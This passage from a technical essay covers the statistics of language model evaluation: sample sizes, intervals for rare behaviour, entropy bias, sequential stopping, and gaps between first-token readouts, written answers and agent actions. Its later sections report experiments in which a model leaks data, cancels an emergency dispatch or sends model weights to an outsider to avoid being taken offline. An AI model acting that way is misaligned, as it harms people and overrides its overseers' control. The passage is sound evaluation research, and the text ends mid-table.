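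For 40 draws or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it is often wider than necessary. I would be more hesitant to drop it for safety tests, because the Wilson interval is less reliable at very low rates.

When the true rate is just under $0.18/n$ (0.18% for 100 completions), a single hit pushes the lower limit above the true rate, so coverage falls to about 84%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

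### Several answers at once

Survey questions and forced-choice items often have more than two answers, and an evaluator may want the whole distribution. A natural measure of the error is the total variation distance between observed and true probabilities. For each answer $i$, the average size of the error is at most its standard error. Adding these up over $k$ answers and halving the sum gives

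$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}$$

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum is largest when all answers are equally likely. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) takes the same route but drops the factor $1-p_i$, so it ends with $k$ instead of $k-1$.

For five answers and 400 completions, the bound is 0.05. The actual average is about 0.04 if the five answers are equally likely, and about 0.02 if one has a probability of 90% and the other four share the rest equally. Each additional answer requires 100 more completions to keep the bound at 0.05. The 31 possible answers in some of the games that Montero-Porras and colleagues used would therefore require 3,000 completions, and a list of 300 airports would require 29,900.

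An average error of 0.05 still leaves many samples with a larger one. Canonne also derives a number of completions that keeps the error below a limit $\varepsilon$ with a chosen probability. The total variation distance equals the largest error in the combined probability of any set of answers, and $k$ answers form $2^k$ sets. The chance that the observed share of one given set is too high by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up this chance over all the sets shows that

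$$n \ge \frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

completions keep the error within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For five answers, a limit of 0.05 and 95% probability, this gives 1,293. The formula holds for every possible distribution, so most real questions need fewer.

Often an estimate only needs to get each answer's percentage right, and then the number of possible answers hardly matters. Thompson (1987), in *Sample Size for Estimating Multinomial Proportions*, calculated how many draws are needed to put all the percentages within a given margin at the same time, whatever the true distribution. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, 510 draws are enough for any number of answers. The worst case is three equally likely answers, because with more answers each has a smaller share and therefore a smaller standard error.

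Fitzpatrick and Scott (1987), in *Quick Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, studied the margin of error published with opinion polls, which is calculated for a single proportion of 50%. When a reader applies this margin to every answer in the poll, the risk that at least one falls outside it is at most twice the risk stated for a single answer, provided the stated risk is small. A 99% margin therefore holds for all answers together at least 98% of the time. For a language model's answers, a 99% margin of five points requires 664 completions.

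These total variation bounds don't cover open-ended questions, where nobody can list the answers in advance. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) states that no sample size works for every distribution if the number of possible answers is unlimited. The number of completions needed depends on how widely the answers are spread, which the evaluator learns only from the data. The bounds apply again if the evaluator sorts the answers into a few categories chosen beforehand, including one for everything else.

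### Entropy comes out too low

Some evaluators summarise an answer distribution by its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. Farquhar and colleagues use entropy over meanings to detect made-up answers. Entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average.

The simplest case has two equally likely answers and two completions. The true entropy is 0.69. Half the time the completions agree and the estimate is 0, and half the time they differ and the estimate is 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. More completions reduce the bias without removing it. The function $-p\ln p$ has second derivative $-1/p$, and the variance of each observed frequency is $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, so the bias is approximately

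$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(-\frac{1}{p_i}\right)\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n} = -\frac{k-1}{2n}$$

For five equally likely answers and ten completions, the bias is about −0.20, against a true entropy of 1.61. Adding $(k-1)/2n$ to the estimate corrects most of the bias when $n$ is much larger than $k$, but it doesn't work for a small sample of a very spread-out distribution. Ten completions can show at most ten different answers, so the uncorrected estimate never exceeds 2.30, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers and a true entropy of 4.61.

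Han, Jiao and Weissman, in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions*, report that estimating entropy directly from answer frequencies takes many more draws than there are possible answers. The best estimators need somewhat fewer, on the order of $k/\ln k$ draws for $k$ possible answers. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) constructs one that corrects the frequency-based estimate where the entropy formula is smooth and uses a polynomial approximation near zero, where the formula is not smooth. Entropies from ten completions per question are not comparable with entropies from a hundred, because the same model will look more certain with ten.

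### Behaviour that never appears

Suppose an evaluator runs the server agent 100 times and sees no deleted log. If the true deletion rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.95%. For $n$ runs with no deletions, the bound is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the upper limit to 3.6%, so a report should specify which one it gives.

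A behaviour with a true rate of 1% leaves no trace in 100 completions 37% of the time. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the evaluator needs 299:

| True rate | Chance of no hit in 100 completions | Completions for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | about 3 million |

Even if none of the 10,000 answers sampled for a request in Angell and colleagues' experiment is harmful, the upper bound on that request's rate of harmful answers is 0.03%. At a million such requests a day, a rate at that bound would produce 300 harmful answers a day.

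The choice of interval matters more here than elsewhere. For zero hits in 30 completions, the upper limit is 8.0% for the Jeffreys interval in Brown and colleagues' table and 11.6% for the exact two-sided interval. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the Jeffreys limit with the exact one when there are no hits.

All these bounds also assume that the classifier catches every hit. If it misses half of the deleted logs, 100 runs with no detected hits are compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

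Seeing a behaviour once is not enough to estimate its rate precisely. One hit in 299 completions gives an exact 95% interval from less than 0.01% to 1.85%. Fisheries scientists have the same problem when they estimate how much of a catch comes from each stock. According to a technical memorandum from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, a sample of 800 fish is almost certain to include one from any stock that makes up 1% of the mixture. But that sample gives a standard error of at most a fifth of the true share only for stocks that make up 3% or more. For a behaviour with a 1% rate, that precision would take about 2,500 completions.

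Sometimes the useful number is the chance of at least one hit in $k$ attempts, for example if a company runs the agent 20 times a day. Putting the observed rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average, for the same reason that entropy is. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, use an unbiased version for tests in which a hit is a solved problem. With $s$ hits in $n$ completions, it is

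$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ completions that contain at least one hit. With two deletions in 100 runs, it gives 36% for 20 attempts, and the simpler formula gives 33%. The unbiased version works only for $k$ up to $n$, so a forecast for 10,000 attempts from 100 completions has to rely on the estimated rate and its wide interval.

### Naming the most common answer

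An evaluator who only wants to know the model's most frequent answer usually needs fewer completions than one who wants to estimate that answer's rate. In the employer example, with 64% yes, 27% no and 9% neither, "yes" is the most frequent answer in about 96% of samples of 20, while estimating its rate to within five percentage points takes 354 completions.

The number of completions needed depends almost entirely on the gap between the leading answers. With two answers at 51% and 49%, it takes about 6,800 completions for a 95% chance that the right one leads. Statisticians avoid taking so many samples by deciding beforehand which gaps are too small to matter. *An Integrated Formulation for Selecting the Most Probable Multinomial Cell* (Chen) combines two ways of doing so. Its procedure must pick the single most probable answer when the true gap is large, but may return a group of answers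 that includes it when the gap is small. For a question split 51 to 49 between yes and no, reporting that the two are about equally common is probably more useful than picking one.

The observed share of the most frequent answer is also biased upward, because the evaluator picks that answer for being ahead in the sample, and part of its lead is luck. If two answers are equally likely and the evaluator draws ten completions, the more frequent one has an average share of 62%. Painsky treats this as a separate problem and derives bounds for the probabilities of the most frequent answers in a sample.

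The table gives the number for each aim at a 95% level, with two different limits for ruling out a rate:

| Aim | Example | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most common answer | 64% yes, 27% no, 9% neither | about 20 |
| Estimate a rate to within five points | any answer, worst case | 385 |
| Rule out a rate of 1% or more | no hits allowed | 299 |
| Rule out a rate of 0.1% or more | no hits allowed | 2,995 |

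Twenty completions are therefore plenty for some purposes but almost useless for ruling out a low rate, since a clean run of 20 still leaves a one-sided upper bound of 14%. A model can also fail such a test even though its true rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, a run of 299 completions is clean only 22% of the time, so an evaluator who expects a rate near the limit has to plan for a larger sample that tolerates some hits.

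### When to stop

All the calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of completions in advance, rather than checking the results along the way and stopping once they look good.

Suppose an evaluator is measuring a behaviour with a true rate of 10%. The evaluator draws ten completions and, if none show the behaviour, stops and reports 0%. Otherwise, the evaluator draws ten more and reports the rate over all twenty. The first ten contain no hits 35% of the time, and the average reported rate is 8.3%. This average is too low because the evaluator reports a first batch with no hits as it is, but averages any other first batch with new data.

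Repeated checks also make false alarms more common. If a model answers yes exactly half the time, a 95% interval from a sample of fixed size excludes 50% about 5% of the time. An evaluator who checks after every 100 completions up to 1,000, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 50%, will report a preference about 19% of the time.

Rerunning a failed test has the same effect. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing none in 299 completions. If the evaluator allows three runs of the test and reports the best one, that chance rises to 14%.

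Planned sequential sampling lets the evaluator stop early while accounting for the repeated checks. The evaluator writes down in advance when to check the results and what result will end the test, then uses calculations that match that plan. With ten checks, a 99.5% interval at each keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, because ten risks of 0.5% add up to 5%. In the test for a 1% rate, the evaluator can safely stop at the first hit, since the model has already failed. To tolerate one hit, the evaluator has to plan for 473 completions from the start.

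Estimates need a correction too. In the example with ten or twenty completions, the rate in the first ten is unbiased because the evaluator always draws them. Averaging that rate over all the ways the observed hits could have fallen reduces its noise without adding bias, which is the Rao–Blackwell principle again. One hit in twenty then counts as 10% instead of 5%, and two hits as 13.1% instead of 10%. The corrected figures are higher because they offset the samples that stopped early at 0%.

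Another plan is to keep sampling until a fixed number of hits $m$ has appeared. If the last hit comes at completion $N$, the unbiased estimate is $(m-1)/(N-1)$. For example, if the target is five hits and the fifth comes at completion 81, the estimate is 5.0%, whereas dividing hits by completions gives 6.2%. This plan suits behaviour of unknown rarity, because the sample grows until there are enough hits for an estimate. It needs a maximum number of completions, because otherwise the test would never end for a model that never shows the behaviour.

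Longjohn and colleagues save money by sampling a set of prompts sequentially. They update a beta distribution for each prompt and use the remaining uncertainty to choose which prompt to sample next. For a given prior, the beta distribution depends only on the counts, so it is the same whether or not the evaluator planned in advance when to stop. The bias in the earlier example remains, however. Over many tests of models with the same true rate, an evaluator who stops when early results are clean and reports the mean of the beta distribution will report lower rates on average than one who always draws twenty completions.

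## Controlled experiments on multiple-choice and survey questions

More completions reduce sampling error, but they can't eliminate the gap between two readouts that measure different things. Researchers have measured that gap on real models by changing only the readout while keeping the model and question fixed.

### The first token against the written answer

Much later work builds on the experiment in *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, February 2024), which tested six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers gave each model 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. For each question, they recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability. They then let the model write a reply by greedy decoding and recorded the option given in the reply. They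 ran every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

Simple string matching correctly identified the chosen option in 55% of test replies, and Mistral 7B did so in 35% before it was trained for the task. The researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained the model on part of them, which raised its accuracy on the held-out replies to 99%.

The two answers mismatched at rates ranging from 13.3% for Llama-2-70B-Chat to 66.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals explain part of the mismatch, and the 7B model refused 51.4% of the time. "Refused" was one of the options, and the researchers measured the probability of its letter too, but a model can also decline in a sentence that contains no letter. Even without refusals, a considerable share of the mismatches remained.

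The two readouts also gave different answer distributions. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token readout for Llama-2-70B-Chat chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The options were in random order, so opinions about public issues could not produce that pattern. The written answers to the same prompt were spread much more evenly.

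On MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question, Llama-2-7B-Chat's text and first token gave different answers to 51.4% of questions. Accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the first token. For the older Mistral 7B, the two readouts differed on 15.1% of questions, but their accuracies were 52.0% and 51.2%. The number of questions that only the text got right was close to the number that only the first token got right, so comparing accuracies alone would not reveal the disagreement.

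For each question, these mismatch rates compare the model's greedy text answer with its most probable answer letter. They don't measure the distance between two distributions, because a question on which the model is split 51 to 49 counts as much as one on which it is nearly certain.

### Option order

Two months later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Look at the Text* which readout is more stable when the order of the options changes. They used MMLU questions with a prompt that asked for a single letter, and shuffled the option texts while keeping the letters fixed. They then calculated the entropy, in bits, of each model's answers across the shuffles. The entropy is zero if the model picks the same option text every time.

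| Model | Mismatch | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Text answers were more stable than first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch between the two, but no more stable for Mistral, which usually begins its reply with the letter. Gemma usually begins with "Answer:", so its first-token readout ranks the letters at a position where the model is about to write a word. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% by that readout, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% by its text answers. Reading the letters two tokens later helped only slightly.

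Some of the stability of text answers in the opinion survey may come from refusals. If refusals count as answers, a model that refuses ten times out of ten has an entropy of zero. This could help explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat, which often refused, had a lower entropy for text (0.41) than for the first token (1.19) under the least restrictive prompt. Mixtral's entropy was higher for text (0.68) than for the first token (0.52).

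Option order also affects text answers. Even the lowest text entropy in the table is about half a bit, and random draws can't be the cause because decoding was greedy. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) summarise tests of nine models in *QSTN*, a paper on software for running surveys with language models. All nine favoured an option more when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option over 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first. When the researchers reversed the options, 50% of responses from Llama-3.3-70B, 69% from Gemini-1.5-Pro and 8% from Llama-3.1-8B stayed fully stable.

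### Newer models and stricter formats

The gap persists in newer small models, but it depends heavily on the prompt. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4-mini. Four people read a sample of 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected version of MMLU and noted which option the model chose in each. The researchers compared these judgements with the most probable letter after the word "Answer:". Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.75 when the prompt left the format of the reply open, 0.90 when it contained worked examples, and 0.94 when it required the form "Answer: C".

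When the model must write "Answer:" and then a letter, the readout uses a position that occurs in the reply anyway. A model that replies freely often explains first, and the readout omits that explanation.

The stricter format also changes the model's answers. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% with free replies to 58.0% with the required form, and from 46.1% to 43.6% on science and mathematics questions. Part of the better agreement therefore comes with different answers, which matters if the evaluator wants to know about free replies.

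Text isn't a perfect reference, because some replies contradict themselves. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supports one option and whose last line names another. The better of two answer-extraction programs flagged 1.9% of the replies as having no valid answer and assigned an option to the rest.

None of the experiments in this section measures the gap on a leading commercial model of 2026. The most recent ones use open models such as Qwen3, so the exact percentages may differ on leading commercial models.

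### Eight readouts on four surveys

A much larger comparison, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), covers 32 million simulated survey responses. The researchers described a real survey respondent to a model and asked it to act as a political scientist and predict that person's answer. Three of the four surveys covered voting in the American election of 2016 (4,270 people, three options) and the German elections of 2017 (1,976 people, nine options) and 2025 (6,771 people, ten options). The fourth was a 2021 American survey, and the researchers used 500 of its respondents and seven of its questions on social and cultural change.

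The experiments used ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. This total counts two Qwen models twice, because they were run with and without reasoning. Each question appeared in four layouts, with the options lettered or unlettered and in original or reversed order. The experiments used both greedy decoding and sampling at each model's default temperature.

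The table describes each readout and gives two of the results. The agreement column gives Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers, across the four layouts for models of 32 to 70 billion parameters. The last column covers all the models and shows how many standard deviations closer each readout came to human groups' answers than first-token probabilities did.

| Readout | How it gets an answer | Agreement across layouts | Gain in match to human groups |
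|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | reads the options' probabilities at the first token | 0.27 | reference |
| First-token restricted | does the same with all other tokens blocked | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Answer prefix | does the same after the words "My answer is" | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Restricted choice | has the model fill one option into a fixed data field | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Restricted reasoning | adds a field for reasoning before the option | 0.69 | 1.09 |
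| Verbalized distribution | has the model write a probability for every option | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| Open-ended classification | has the model reply freely, then sort its reply into an option | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Open-ended distribution | has the model reply freely, then turn its reply into probabilities | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The low agreement figure for first-token probabilities may still be too high, because the agreement figures exclude results with more than 10% invalid responses, and readouts based on token probabilities were more likely to exceed that limit.

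The researchers averaged the predictions for groups, such as all women or everyone in one state, and compared each average with the group's actual answers. The verbalized distribution came closest overall and on three of the four surveys. On the 2025 German survey, the open-ended distribution was slightly closer. For the 2016 American vote, the verbalized distribution's lead over first-token probabilities was not statistically significant, and open-ended classification did significantly worse than first-token probabilities. At predicting individual respondents, restricted choice did best on the three election surveys and restricted reasoning did best on the fourth survey. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen models didn't consistently help.

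The experiment asked models to predict other people's answers, never to give their own views. It is good evidence about how to simulate a survey. A low kappa is also a sign that a first-token result may depend on an arbitrary choice of layout. But a kappa of 0.74 doesn't show that restricted choice would return the opinions a model expresses when asked.

### Where the readouts agree

In a small test of two larger models, sampling the answer and taking the most probable letter gave almost the same accuracy. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari et al., 2025) tests whether models can pick the moral of each of 709 fables and short stories from five options, giving only its letter. For 100 of the stories, the paper compares the first token generated at temperature 1 with the most probable letter at the same position. Over three runs, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 70.0% correct with the generated token and 71.0%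 with the most probable letter, while GPT-4o averaged 83.0% and 81.5%.

Label mass explains why a prompt for a bare letter should produce this result. When the letters hold nearly all the probability, the reply almost always opens with one, and greedy decoding can give a different answer only if the reply later switches from the top letter to another answer. Most of the mismatch in the 2024 experiments comes from models that open with something else, such as a refusal or "Answer:". Marcuzzo and colleagues report a similar case, in which the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 fell from 70.6% to 50.4% without an example in the prompt, mainly because many of its replies were not in the required format.

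The close scores also suggest that both models put most of their probability on a single letter for most fables. If the probability were spread across several letters, the most probable letter would usually be right more often than a sampled one, as in Miller's true/false example.

The test is narrow, though. It compares average accuracy, which was also nearly equal for Mistral 7B on MMLU even though 15% of the answers differed. Both readouts use the same token, so the test can't detect whether a model would have chosen differently in a full reply. A fable has one correct moral, whereas a model may be much more evenly split on an opinion question.

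### Three standards of success

These experiments define success differently. Wang, Molfese and their colleagues test whether a readout matches the answer the model writes. Ahnert and colleagues test whether it matches people's answers and whether it stays the same when the layout changes. *Look at the Text* also tests whether it stays the same, but under changes in option order and typing errors. Only the comparison with the model's own text gives direct evidence about its answer distribution.

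A readout that matches people's answers well can still be a poor match for the model's own. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions, each with descriptions of 100 different people. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model once to describe the population's answers reduced the distance to 0.22. But when the researchers repeated a question 50 times for the same described person, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of the question-person combinations.

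In an artificial task, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly wrote 70% and 30%. That description overestimates how often the model answers B by 30 percentage points.

A stable readout can also be misleading. If a model's written answers change with the order of the options, a readout that stays constant is wrong for at least one order. In Ahnert and colleagues' table, adding "My answer is" to the restricted first-token readout improved the match to human groups but lowered agreement across layouts from 0.53 to 0.32. An evaluator could defend either version by choosing the standard after seeing the results.

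The standards tend to agree when a question has a correct answer that most people know. In the test on irony and metaphor by Tsvilodub and colleagues, more accurate readouts generally also fitted human answers better. Opinion questions have no correct answer for the model and the public to agree on.

### Do the repairs recover the free answer?

With **an answer prefix**, the model's reply starts with words such as "My answer is", and the option probabilities are read after them. This can greatly raise label mass. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question and then asks how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one test on Qwen3-4B, the most probable first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases, because the model began by answering the quoted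 question. The permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about $10^{-15}$, but rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a forecast that looked ordinary.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts scored 0.49 at ranking correct readers above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.62 when the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The prefix made the numbers more predictive, but they may not match the forecasts the model would have written after answering the quoted question.

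A readout taken after a fixed prefix measures the answers only in replies that begin with that prefix. Suppose 5% of a model's free replies begin with "My answer is" and 90% of those say yes, as do 50% of all other replies. The true rate of yes is 52%, but the prefix readout gives 90%. A prefix can also make a refusal much less likely, since few refusals begin that way.

A badly matched prefix can even lower label mass. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, reports that the probability of a valid bare number fell below 0.0001 for Mistral-7B-Instruct when its reply was given a prefilled opening. After Guo and colleagues added one missing space before the reply, Mistral's top token was an answer letter in under 2% of cases, down from 47%.

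**Restricting the vocabulary** blocks every token except those of the permitted answers. At the first token, this is the same calculation as rescaling the label probabilities, so it can't correct for low label mass. It helps when a service returns only the 20 most probable tokens and some options are missing, which may be one reason it raised agreement across layouts in Ahnert and colleagues' experiment.

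Blocking invalid tokens at each step can also distort the probabilities of answers that are several tokens long. In the earlier example, SUPPORTS had probability 0.35 and REFUTES 0.45, so SUPPORTS makes up 44% of the replies with a valid label. But their first tokens, "S" and "REF", had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. If software blocks all other tokens at each step, it picks "S" 53% of the time and then has to finish the word, so SUPPORTS becomes the more likely answer.

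Restricted choice adds instructions and a fixed data field, which probably makes the permitted answers more natural at that position. But the model still can't refuse unless refusal is on the list. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused half of the opinion questions, so without that option, a listed answer would replace its most common outcome. If an application forces its model to fill in the same field, however, the application uses the restricted output, so an evaluator should test that.

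**Forcing a letter after reasoning** keeps more of the model's own text. Karmakar and Chatterjee had models reason about science questions before answering, then read the answers in two ways: by forcing a letter at the end and by searching the replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is C". The two methods gave nearly the same accuracy for four of the five models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy was 71.0% with the search and 89.6% with the forced letter, because repetitive text that ran into the length limit caused errors in the search. For those replies, the forced letter may be an answer the model would never have reached by itself.

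**Correcting for option bias** removes the part of a letter's probability that doesn't depend on the option next to it. The follow-up by Wang and colleagues tested one such correction, PriDe. It reduced bias further for Mistral 7B, whose replies usually start with the letter. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, where mismatch was above 50%, the uncorrected text answers were less biased than the corrected probabilities. PriDe shifts probability between the letters, so it can't account for replies that begin with something else.

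An evaluator can also randomise the order and wording and average the results. Jang and colleagues did this with their simulated respondents and brought the pooled answers 21% closer to the human survey. The average describes a mixture of prompts, and the model may not answer in those proportions under any single prompt. If an application always lists the options in the same order, that order affects the answers its users get, so an estimate of those answers should include the effect.

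## Controlled experiments on choices, predictions and actions

The experiments on exam and survey questions mostly compared two ways of reading a model's answer to one question. Safety evaluators usually want to know more, such as whether a model that picks "leak the document" from two listed options would also leak it while working through a company's mailbox.

If the two results differ, there are two possible causes. Write $D(x)$ for the rate that a deterministic readout gives on prompt $x$, and $S(x)$ for the rate that repeated sampling would approach on the same prompt. If the token probabilities come from a forced-choice prompt $x_1$ and the actions from another prompt $x_2$, then

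$$S(x_2) - D(x_1) = \underbrace{S(x_1) - D(x_1)}_{\text{readout gap}} + \underbrace{S(x_2) - S(x_1)}_{\text{question gap}}$$

A readout gap means that the token probabilities don't match how the model answers the forced-choice prompt. A question gap means that the model responds differently to the two prompts, so even a perfect readout of one wouldn't predict the other. An evaluator can separate the two gaps by sampling completions of the forced-choice prompt. Suppose the token probabilities give a 20% rate of leaking and the agent leaks the document in 50% of runs. If sampling the forced-choice prompt gives 22%, then two points of the 30-point gap come from the readout and 28 come from the change of question.

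### Moral ratings from one prompt

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) provides a check on the readout gap alone. The researchers had models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure what people care about when they judge right and wrong. The models had to begin each reply with a rating from 0 to 5 and then give their reasoning.

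For five OpenAI models, the researchers read the probabilities of the six digits at the first token and used them to calculate how much the ratings vary between repeated answers and between personas at any temperature. They then sampled 50 replies per persona and question from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The sampled results agreed well with the calculated ones.

The prompt meets almost every condition for the two readouts to agree, because the rating is a single token and comes before the reasoning. The interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so some digits were missing, but two very different assumptions about the missing digits' probabilities gave nearly the same results. But the check covers averages over thousands of ratings, so errors on individual questions could cancel out.

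The main comparison of 15 models uses ten sampled replies per persona and question at temperature 0.1. A model's robustness is defined as one divided by the average standard deviation of its repeated ratings. Ten replies underestimate that standard deviation on average if the model rarely departs from its usual rating. Suppose a model answers 4 in 99% of replies and 3 in the other 1%. The true standard deviation is 0.10, but 90% of samples of ten contain no 3 and give a standard deviation of zero. The average over all samples is 0.03. A model with this pattern on every question would look about three times as robust as it is.

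In the published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a robustness of 108 and Grok 4 has 3.3. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, but the bias may exaggerate it. The agreement between readouts at 0.4 and above doesn't show whether it does, because variation is rarer at 0.1. Using token probabilities would avoid the bias for models that expose them and take 3,000 requests per model instead of 30,000.

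### An answer label and the action after it

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager extend the comparison from answers to actions. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts that pair 14 goals with 18 harms. In each conflict, the model can preserve its goal only by doing the harm. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms range from leaking an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and knowingly leaving someone to die.

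The forced-choice prompt contains both options and an instruction to answer with a single letter, and it ends with "Final answer:". The researchers used five wordings and both option orders, for ten prompts per conflict. For each prompt, they read the probability $w$ of the harmful label at temperature 0.7.

The researchers then put a label into the transcript as the model's answer. They either drew it from the model's own probabilities or chose it themselves. A new message told the model to act by calling one of two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines it. The message also said that both actions were still allowed and that the model could reconsider. Choosing the label themselves let the researchers measure how the model acts after an answer it would almost never give by itself.

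They collected five actions for each of the 2,520 prompts: three after drawn labels and one after each inserted label. The model called the harmful tool after 2,483 of the 2,520 inserted harmful labels, or 98.5%, and after 71 of the 2,520 inserted refusal labels, or 2.8%. A regression that adjusts for wording and order puts these rates at 98.1% and 3.4%. They are the $q_1$ and $q_0$ of the formula for two labels that do not fully settle the outcome, so

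$$P(\text{harmful action}) \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,w$$

The same two rates, one for each inserted label, fit nearly all the conflicts. The researchers measured the fit with log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a prediction gave to the action the model took. Because the outcomes were almost evenly split, a constant guess scores about 0.69. Using the inserted label to predict the action lowered the loss by 0.592, and letting the two rates vary with the conflict lowered it by only another 0.013.

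The agreement is close, but the setup makes agreement more likely. The model's apparent choice is already in the transcript when it acts, and the two tools repeat the two options. The 98% therefore shows that the model rarely contradicts an answer it seems to have just given. Every action in this experiment follows a letter, so the results don't show what the model would do if it weren't asked for a letter first. Extra runs that went straight to the tools would test that.

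Most conflicts are also easy to predict. The probability of the harmful choice is near 0 for 62 of them and near 1 for 135, which leaves only 55 that could reveal a moderate error in the predicted rate. The inserted labels still let the researchers estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ where $w$ is extreme.

The formula also allows a large relative error for rare behaviour. If the harmful label has a probability of 0.1%, the predicted rate of harmful actions is 3.5%, 35 times as high. The 3.4% is an average and may be lower in conflicts where the model strongly prefers to refuse. But an evaluator can't rule out a 1% rate of harmful actions from the label probability alone.

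### The same conflicts in a scenario

For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote short fictional scenarios containing all the relevant facts. The model had to pick a letter, describe its next action in a sentence, or make one tool call. In another set of runs, it worked as an agent with a simulated mailbox.

To compare these results, the researchers treat the harmful rate as the product of a resolution rate and a harmful share. The resolution rate is the proportion of responses in which the model either chooses the harm or clearly refuses it and accepts the loss of its goal. The harmful share is the proportion of those resolved responses in which the model chooses the harm. All other responses count as unresolved, including those that offer a safe alternative, never address the conflict, or pass the decision to a human, although many evaluators would consider passing the decision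 to a human the right response.

| How the model responds | Harmful rate | Resolution rate | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, picks a letter | 37.5% | 100% (by design) | 37.5% |
| Scenario, writes a sentence | 47.8% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Scenario, makes a tool call | 73.8% | 86.9% | 84.9% |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | 45.3% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| Mailbox, messages already open | 25.4% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
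| Mailbox, messages closed | 2.8% | 15.8% | 17.6% |

Answering with a sentence instead of a letter raises the harmful share by 14.6 points, from 37.5% to 52.1%. The harmful rate rises by only 10.3 points because some written responses are unresolved. Making a tool call instead of writing a sentence adds another 26 points to the harmful rate. This increase comes entirely from the harmful share, because the resolution rate falls slightly.

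These averages don't show whether the gaps come from the readout or the question, but one conflict that was tested in every format gives a clearer answer. In this conflict, the model's goal is to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes, and the harmful action is sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider.

| Format | Harmful | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, letter | 84% | 16% | – |
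| Scenario, letter | below 0.1% | above 99.9% | – |
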